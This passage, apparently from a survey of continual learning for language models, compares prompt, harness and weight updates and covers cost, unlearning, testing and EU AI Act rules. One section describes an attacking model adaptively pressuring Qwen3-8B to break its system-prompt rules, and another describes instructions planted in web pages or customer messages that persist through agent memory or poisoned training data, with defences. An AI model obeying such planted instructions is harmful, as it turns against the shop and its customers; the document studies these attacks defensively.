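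Fast-slow training also changed the model less. At equal reward, the model's output probabilities were up to 70 per cent closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This seems to have left it better able to learn a new task. The researchers took models trained on mathematics and trained them on the claim-checking task with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0 per cent within 40 steps and stayed there. The one from fast-slow training learned the task nearly as well as a model with no earlier training. With physics as the first task, the gap was much smaller, 24.2 per cent against 19.9.

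In another run, the task changed every 200 steps. When it switched from checking claims to predicting program output, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5 per cent to a peak of 21.1, while fast-slow training reached 39.8.

Tiwari and colleagues then tested the final prompts and weights separately. On the claim-checking task, the trained weights scored 11.6 per cent with the original prompt, the original weights scored 10.6 per cent with the new prompt, and the trained weights with the new prompt scored 21.2 per cent. In mathematics, almost all of the gain, from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent, came from the weights.

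Prompts can also get training started. The untrained model almost always failed at a puzzle about finding a path between two points in a network, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from for about 250 steps. GEPA could improve the prompt using feedback on where each path went wrong, and fast-slow training began earning rewards after about 50 steps.

### Searching over the whole harness

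A model's *harness* is the code that controls what enters its context, how it calls tools and when it stops. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) alternates between changing a model's weights and changing its harness. In the weight phase, the model trains on its own successful attempts. In the harness phase, another language model reads logs of past attempts and writes new versions of the harness, and software keeps the version that scores best on 256 training examples.

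Whether the harness or the weights needed changing depended on the task. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, harness search alone matched the best accuracy from training alone with about 6 per cent as many rollouts. It did this mainly by improving retrieval, raising the share of attempts that found a document containing the answer from 26.9 to 60.6 per cent. Training raised that share only modestly, but was better at getting the model to extract the right answer from a document it had found.

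On competition mathematics, harness search alone scored 0.4 per cent and training alone scored 15.4 per cent. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, ran out of tokens before finishing in 95.8 per cent of its attempts. New harnesses limited response length and added a step to recover a final answer, but its responses still ran too long. Training cut the share of unfinished attempts to 30.8 per cent. After a little training, harness search began to help in mathematics too, and alternating between search and training raised the score to 24.8 per cent.

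The alternating method worked best with short phases. When the researchers finished all the training before starting the harness search, the model scored only 15.6 per cent in mathematics, hardly more than with training alone. A long training phase fits the model to a harness that the search will then change. The alternating method reached 28.3 per cent when the training phases were shorter than in the main experiment.

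Kim and colleagues report each run at the point where it scored highest on the test questions, so all these scores are somewhat too high. They also tested a version of fast-slow training that used their own update methods and changed only the prompts and weights. It did worse on the search questions than either training or harness search alone, so combining text and weight changes doesn't always help.

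### New domains, changed facts and longer tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two, GEPA and ACE, change only text. Four, including GRPO, supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, change the weights. Of the last two, Cartridges stores a compressed form of the context, and In-Place TTT makes temporary updates for each input.

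In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer questions about financial reports, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA quickly raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Self-distillation was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

GEPA's loss can't be forgetting in the usual sense, because the weights never changed. The experiment carried a single prompt from stage to stage, and GEPA rewrote it during the biology stage. An engineer could save the financial prompt and reload it for financial questions, if the software can select the right prompt for each question. The earlier weights of a retrained model are harder to recover unless someone has saved a copy.

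Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, with 500 changes in each of three updates. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1. GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 after the last update, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved less than GEPA on changed facts, but it was the only weight-training method that improved on them without lowering the score on unchanged facts. The researchers did not test retrieval, the obvious method for facts that change every month.

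GRPO did badly when the reward was mostly noise. The model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days. Sound reasoning often led to a wrong prediction, and bad reasoning to a right one, so GRPO sometimes reinforced bad reasoning, and accuracy fell. GEPA, which searches for better prompts, also did badly. It added general advice about analysing finances to the prompt, which didn't help the model predict price changes in later years.

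The last experiment tested models on chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from 0 to 40.0 per cent. The models differed in size and only the smaller one learned from a stronger agent, so the results don't show which method works better.

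Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. Their results support that conclusion for a system that carries one evolving prompt, but they provide less evidence about a system that stores many texts and retrieves the relevant one.

### An attacker that adapts

Training had its clearest win in *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt with several complex rules, and another model tried over several turns to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model changed its approach as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B faced 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers tested it on all five groups at the end.

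The model followed the rules 27.2 per cent of the time without adaptation and 24.1 per cent with examples from earlier conversations in its context. Two reinforcement learning methods reached 43.9 and 49.0 per cent, and SDPO reached 75.2. SDPO also did best on scenarios the model hadn't yet seen, with 61.2 per cent against 28.3 for examples in context, and its performance on earlier scenarios fell the least.

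The CLaaS system trains while the agent is in use. It stores each conversation and reuses it for up to 25 updates with the reinforcement learning methods and 50 with SDPO. Reuse is limited because the stored conversations come from older versions of the model. When the researchers raised the limit from 25 to 50 for one of the reinforcement learning methods, training became unstable. Fallah and colleagues, who built the system, have tested it on only this one task.

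### Why the experiments disagree

In xarray and AppWorld, the model lacked information, such as where a function was or how to call a program, and a record of an earlier attempt supplied it. In the attack experiment, the model already had the rules in its context but failed to follow them under pressure, so more text could add little information that it lacked. Examples of old attacks may also have been a poor guide to new ones.

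| Experiment | What the model mainly lacked | What worked better alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, except the database | Knowledge of its surroundings | Context |
| Kim and colleagues, search questions | Relevant documents | About equal, but harness search took far fewer rollouts |
| Kim and colleagues, mathematics | The ability to finish in time | Weights |
| Fallah and colleagues, attacks | Consistency in following rules | Weights |

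This explanation also fits fast-slow training, where the prompt accounted for about half of the gain in checking claims but almost none of the gain in mathematics. The explanation is only a rough guide, because most tasks require both information and good habits. On the database tasks, which are a mixed case, context and GRPO did about equally well, and combining them worked best.

The number of attempts also matters, because GRPO needs many. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, it had 32 attempts per task, or 704 over the 22 xarray tasks. In the earlier comparison with GEPA, it had 24,000 per task. GRPO might have caught up with context over a longer run of tasks. Fallah and colleagues found that a few attempts can also be enough if the system reuses them and the feedback is informative.

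The quality of the feedback may explain why SDPO was the best method against attacks but left Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse than before across the four environments. SDPO's teacher has extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that such a teacher may tend to go straight to the answer because it has less need to explore. The student would then copy this habit without the information that makes it safe. SDPO did reduce trial queries on the database tasks without raising success. In the attack experiment, the model could see everything it needed, so imitating a better-informed teacher was less risky. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

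### Training while solving one problem

In these experiments, an agent learns from one task to do better on another. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model on a single unsolved problem while the model was trying to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, has to find only one excellent solution. It doesn't matter if the model gets worse at everything else, because the researchers can keep the solution and discard the trained weights.

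The experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on problems where software can give each solution a graded score, such as how fast a program runs. In each of 50 steps, the model wrote 512 solutions, and their scores determined the update to a LoRA adapter. Many attempts started from promising earlier solutions, which the software had stored. A full run cost about $500.

GRPO would reward every attempt that beats the average. TTT-Discover concentrates on the very best. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its original weights, the advantage of an attempt with reward R is

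exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)] − 1

where E is the average over the group and β sets how strongly the method favours the top. Suppose one program fails and scores 0, one matches the existing record and scores 1.0, and one is faster and scores 1.2. The average is 0.73, so GRPO would give them advantages of −0.73, +0.27 and +0.47. With β = 10, TTT-Discover gives them −1.00, −0.64 and +1.64. It makes the program that only matches the record less likely, although that program beat the average.

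The researchers tested different parts of the method by switching them on and off on a matrix operation used in protein modelling. The best human entry in an earlier competition took 1,371 microseconds. Each result below is for the fastest program from a single run.

| Builds on earlier solutions | Trains the weights | Fastest program, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes, with ordinary rewards | 5,329 |
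| No | Yes, favouring the best | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes, with ordinary rewards | 1,986 |
| Yes | Yes, favouring the best | 1,203 |

Training did almost nothing without the store of earlier solutions. Using the store with a frozen model cut the time by more than half, but only training and the store together beat the human entry. The gain from training also depended on favouring the best attempts, since training with ordinary rewards improved little on the frozen model.

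### Whether discovery needs new weights

Aubakirova and Bornstein think in-context learning is enough when an answer already exists, which could suggest that finding something new requires changing the weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also lean toward this conclusion, comparing a frozen model that keeps searching to a student who never absorbs the ideas behind an assignment.

Their own results contradict the strong form of this claim. One of their problems, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no difference between a number in one set and a number in the other comes up too often. Mathematicians want to know how low the highest count can go, as a fraction of n, when n is large, and a good construction proves an upper bound. The best human bound was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches by prompting frozen models,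 lowered it to 0.380924. Simply sampling 25,600 solutions from the frozen gpt-oss-120b gave 0.380906, and TTT-Discover reached 0.380876.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that beats the best one known. By that definition, frozen models had already made two discoveries on this problem before training produced a third, better one. On another problem in the study, an AlphaEvolve result remained better than TTT-Discover's. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that training during a search can find better solutions with the same number of attempts. Even this claim applies only to problems with graded scores, because the method can't yet use rewards that only mark an attempt right or wrong. Many attempts at a mathematical proof have no obvious score between the two.

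AI systems proved much more famous results later in 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, along with a version that a computer can check. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account that its agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. If the agents' weights stayed fixed throughout, this would be a far stronger counterexample than the Erdős bound. But the case can't settle the argument, because neither the proof nor the length of the run shows whether the weights stayed fixed. A system can also train between attempts, as TTT-Discover does. Even with fixed weights, the agents would have relied on what the model had learned in earlier training.

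### Whether context will be enough

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes the view that continual learning is a problem of building systems. On this view, a combination of models, memory and retrieval could, with more context and computation, behave just like a system that keeps learning, so the models' weights would not need to change.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' results give this view some support, because context produced most of the improvement in their experiment even though it was tightly limited. When the software kept the best attempt from every round, the final records covered an average of only three to six of the 21 earlier xarray tasks. A model with a million-token window could hold about 13 times as much. The small models in these experiments may also be worse than leading models at using what they read.

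*Continual Learning in Transition* accepts that improving the harness achieves part of what continual learning is meant to achieve. It objects that people still make most of these improvements by hand, whereas a system that learns should acquire and update its own abilities through experience. WHALE weakens this objection somewhat, because a language model writes the new harnesses and an automatic test selects among them. The earlier objection about persistence still applies to these harnesses.

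The better argument for changing weights comes from cases where text failed. New harnesses couldn't make Qwen3.5-2B finish its mathematics, and examples of past attacks didn't help Qwen3-8B follow its rules. A stronger model might do both with the right text. But that ability would come from its developer's training, so someone would still have to update weights, though perhaps not the shop. If each new release fixes the habits that the shop's prompts can't, the shop could rely on context alone. It would have a reason to train a model itself if its agent kept making a mistake that neither better text nor a newer model corrected.

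## Cost, reversal, deletion and re-testing

Text in the context costs money every time the model reads it, while the shop pays for training only once. If both would fix the same problem, the cheaper choice depends on how many questions customers ask. Training pays for itself after N calls to the model, where

N = training cost / (extra tokens per call × price per token)

Suppose the shop's policies fill 20,000 tokens of each prompt, and $3,000 of training would remove the need to include them (both figures are invented). As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens. Including the policies then costs $0.04 a call, so training pays for itself after 75,000 calls.

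*Prompt caching* raises the number of calls needed for training to pay off. If every request opens with the same text, the provider can keep the processed version and charge less for reusing it. At Sonnet 5.5's cached price of $0.10 per million tokens, the policies cost $0.002 a call, so training pays off after 1.5 million calls.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cached price | Calls to pay off | Calls to pay off, cached |
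|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 1,500,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.10 | 75,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 37,500 | 750,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 18,750 | 750,000 |

The figures in the last column are too high for a shop with few customers, because writing text to the cache costs extra. Caching text for an hour costs twice the normal input price, or $0.08 for the policies on Sonnet 5.5. If 100 customers ask questions in that hour, the average cost is about $0.0028 a call, and training pays off after roughly 1.1 million calls. With five customers an hour, it pays off after about 170,000 calls.

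Retrieval also lowers the cost by sending less text. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has 2,500 tokens. Sending one such page without caching costs $0.005 a call on Sonnet 5.5, so the break-even point is 600,000 calls.

The formula assumes that the trained model costs the same to run and that the training lasts. If the shop changes its policies every three months and pays $3,000 to retrain the model each time, it needs 75,000 uncached calls per quarter to break even. The $3,000 must also cover writing the training examples and testing the result.

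### Undoing a change

If the new returns page has a mistake, the shop can restore the old file. Engineers can reverse training too by saving a copy of the weights beforehand, but reloading that copy undoes everything the model has learned since. Suppose the shop trains its model on refunds in January, delivery in February and gift cards in March, then discovers an error in the February examples. The shop has to go back to the January weights and repeat the March training, which may turn out differently because it starts from different weights. A separate adapter for each subject makes this easier, as long as the adapters don't depend on one another.

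### Deleting a document

Deletion is a stricter requirement than reversal, because nobody should be able to recover the information afterwards. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase a complaint that includes medical details. The shop can delete the file and its entries in the index, then search for the complaint to check that it is gone. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, counts such changes to a document store as a way to make a model forget. These changes are especially useful with commercial models, whose weights the shop can't access. Telling the model in its prompt not to reveal a fact is weaker, because the fact stays in the weights and a determined user may extract it.

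Deleting the file isn't always enough. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) separates five levels of deletion:

1. removing the file itself
2. invalidating representations made from it, such as embeddings
3. repairing summaries that drew on it
4. removing what a model's weights learned from it
5. certifying that nobody can recover it

If the shop's agent has condensed 200 complaints into a page of advice, that page may still mention the customer's illness after the shop completes the first two levels.

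A deleted record can also affect later searches. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that the links between neighbouring embeddings in an index can stay distorted after a record is deleted. New records can inherit the distortion, so it may get worse as the index grows. The shop should therefore check both whether the deleted record's identifier still appears and which passages its searches return.

### Removing a fact from weights

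Aubakirova and Bornstein, the investors who argue for continual learning, concede that training has no operation for subtraction. *Machine unlearning* tries to approximate one. A common method, GradDiff, raises the loss on the facts to forget while lowering it on facts to keep:

θ′ = θ + η∇L_forget − η∇L_keep

This makes the old answers less likely, but the model may still contain the information behind them and output it when someone asks in a different way.

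In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. In one experiment, they tried to make Llama 3.2 3B forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. Direct test questions named the disaster, for example asking how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. Reverse questions gave the fact and asked for the event, and indirect questions referred to "the disaster of January 1986". Each question had 15 variants, and the researchers counted a fact as forgotten only if none of the variants revealed it.

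The researchers trained the model on an existing dataset and on their own, SUITE, which has more examples of what to forget and what to keep. The table gives the percentage of the 25 facts the model retained, and its score on other facts after training on SUITE.

| Method | Older data, direct questions | Older data, any question | SUITE, direct questions | SUITE, any question | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
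| No unlearning | 92 | 100 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GradDiff | 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 16 | 96 | 8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 4 | 100 | 8 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

RMU, which redirects the activations in one layer, seemed to have removed nearly all the facts when the questions were direct, but every fact came out under some other wording. JensUn++, the researchers' own method, trains the model to decline such questions. With the SUITE data, it hid all 25 facts, and the model lost almost no other knowledge. So unlearning can pass a demanding test, but this test covered one event and a small model, and the method's designers also wrote it. Even a score of zero means only that these particular questions did not bring out the facts.

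*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests unlearning with questions that describe a person or product without naming it and ask the model to choose another fact about the same subject. Across three unlearning methods, Qwen3-8B still correctly answered 58 to 69 per cent of the questions, all of which it had answered correctly before unlearning. It also wrote the supposedly forgotten name in its reasoning about 90 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B forgot more, scoring 35 to 40 per cent, but its accuracy on subjects it was meant to keep fell from 100 per cent to between 37 and 52 per cent.

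The safest course is never to train on the customer's complaint. The shop can find and remove the copies if the complaint is only in the document store, but once it is in the weights, the surest remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before that training.

### Side effects of narrow training

Unlearning is a narrow kind of fine-tuning, and its effects can spread beyond what it targets, as they did in the Challenger experiment. After GradDiff training on the older data, the model's score on general-knowledge questions, such as the year of Julius Caesar's assassination, fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Its score on questions that merely resembled the training questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres, fell from 36 to 6 per cent.

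The damage was also hard to predict from the subject of the training. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". Of the unlearning methods they show, only JensUn++ left the model able to answer "L". But with the older data, even JensUn++ stopped the model answering any questions about the space shuttle's other flights and history. It had scored 44 per cent on those questions before unlearning. Some methods also replaced the forgotten answer with an invented one. One unlearned model made up damaging allegations when the researchers asked about a celebrity's private life.

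These are mostly losses of knowledge, like the catastrophic forgetting described earlier. Aubakirova and Bornstein warn that narrow fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model misbehave broadly, which is worse, though they give no figures. Because of both risks, if the shop trains a model on refunds, it also has to test the model on delivery, complaints and safety, since any of them may have changed.

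### Testing the model and the system around it

A frozen model can stay unchanged for months, so its test results stay valid for the contexts tested. Aubakirova and Bornstein point out that one test or certification is not enough for a model that learns continuously, because it keeps changing.

Retraining raises the same difficulty each time. Suppose the shop tests a fine-tuned model on 300 varied questions and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, a clean result would have a probability of

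0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the shop can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That confidence applies only to the weights it tested. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes this point about regulated products. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare an expected level of accuracy, from December 2027 at the earliest, but a test of one fine-tuned version doesn't describe the next. The paper argues that the declared figure should describe the whole training recipe, which means testing several models trained the same way. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for retraining a medical device in advance. Later versions then need no new application if they follow the plan and meet its criteria.

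The shop's chatbot can change its answers even when its weights are frozen. A new returns page can push another page out of the search results, and Mitra and Mahmud found that rewording a prompt can change many answers without changing the average score. Even with an identical context, the answer can vary between runs.

The shop should therefore test the whole system whenever any part of it changes. To repeat a test, it needs a record of the model version, the prompts, the search settings, the documents and any stored notes. Running 500 questions, each with 20,000 tokens of policies, costs $20 for input on Sonnet 5.5 without caching, or $10 with Anthropic's discount for work that can wait. Checking the answers will probably cost more.

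### Planted text in stored notes

Someone can plant instructions for an agent in a web page or customer message, which is known as *prompt injection*. If the agent doesn't store notes, these instructions usually lose their effect when the session ends. But Xu and colleagues point out that if the agent automatically saves untrusted text to memory, the instructions can return in later sessions and affect other tasks.

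This risk depends on how the software saves notes. The shop can limit the risk by keeping customers' text separate from the agent's instructions, recording where each note came from, and requiring approval before a note affects other customers. If planted text still gets through, staff can find the note and delete it, along with anything the agent wrote because of it.

Training on customers' conversations doesn't avoid the problem. Aubakirova and Bornstein describe poisoned training data as a slow, persistent form of prompt injection that ends up in the weights. The shop then has no note to find, so it has to use unlearning or restore an old copy of the model.

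### How the EU treats modified models

The difference between changing weights and changing text also matters legally under the AI Act. The Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models duties such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. A company that modifies somebody else's model can become a provider too, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when.

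A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The European Commission (2025) uses *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an indicator of such a change. The threshold for the modification is a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

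Few companies will reach it. For many language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Full fine-tuning leaves P the same, so the threshold amounts to a third of the original tokens. One example in the guidelines is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. A modifier would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens, which is 100,000 times as many as Tang and colleagues used to teach a model 200 Wikipedia passages.

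Retrieval and prompting stay below any such threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and a frozen model has no updates. For models with systemic risk, it counts all compute used in training, including compute used to generate private training data, even examples the developer discards. A million rollouts therefore count if a developer uses them to produce training data for a model with systemic risk, but not if a company uses them to choose a prompt. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the compute thresholds it surveyed imposes a duty based on the compute used to run a model.

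Training compute is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Training the small Llama model with GradDiff on one historical event lowered its general-knowledge score by 22 points, though the compute used was far below the one-third threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for changes below the threshold. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes somebody else made.

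The threshold comes from guidelines that aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the new training data.

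Changes to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, are subject to a separate test that doesn't depend on compute. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a change is a "substantial modification" if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A new prompt could be a substantial modification without any training, for instance if it turns a tool that ranks applicants into one that selects employees for dismissal.

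*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports a simpler rule from the legal scholars Hacker and Holweg, who would class retrieval, system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and heavier fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback as substantial ones. The paper itself treats the generator as an AI model, but not the component that only retrieves data. That distinction is clear when the retriever is a keyword index, but less clear when it is a trained embedding model.
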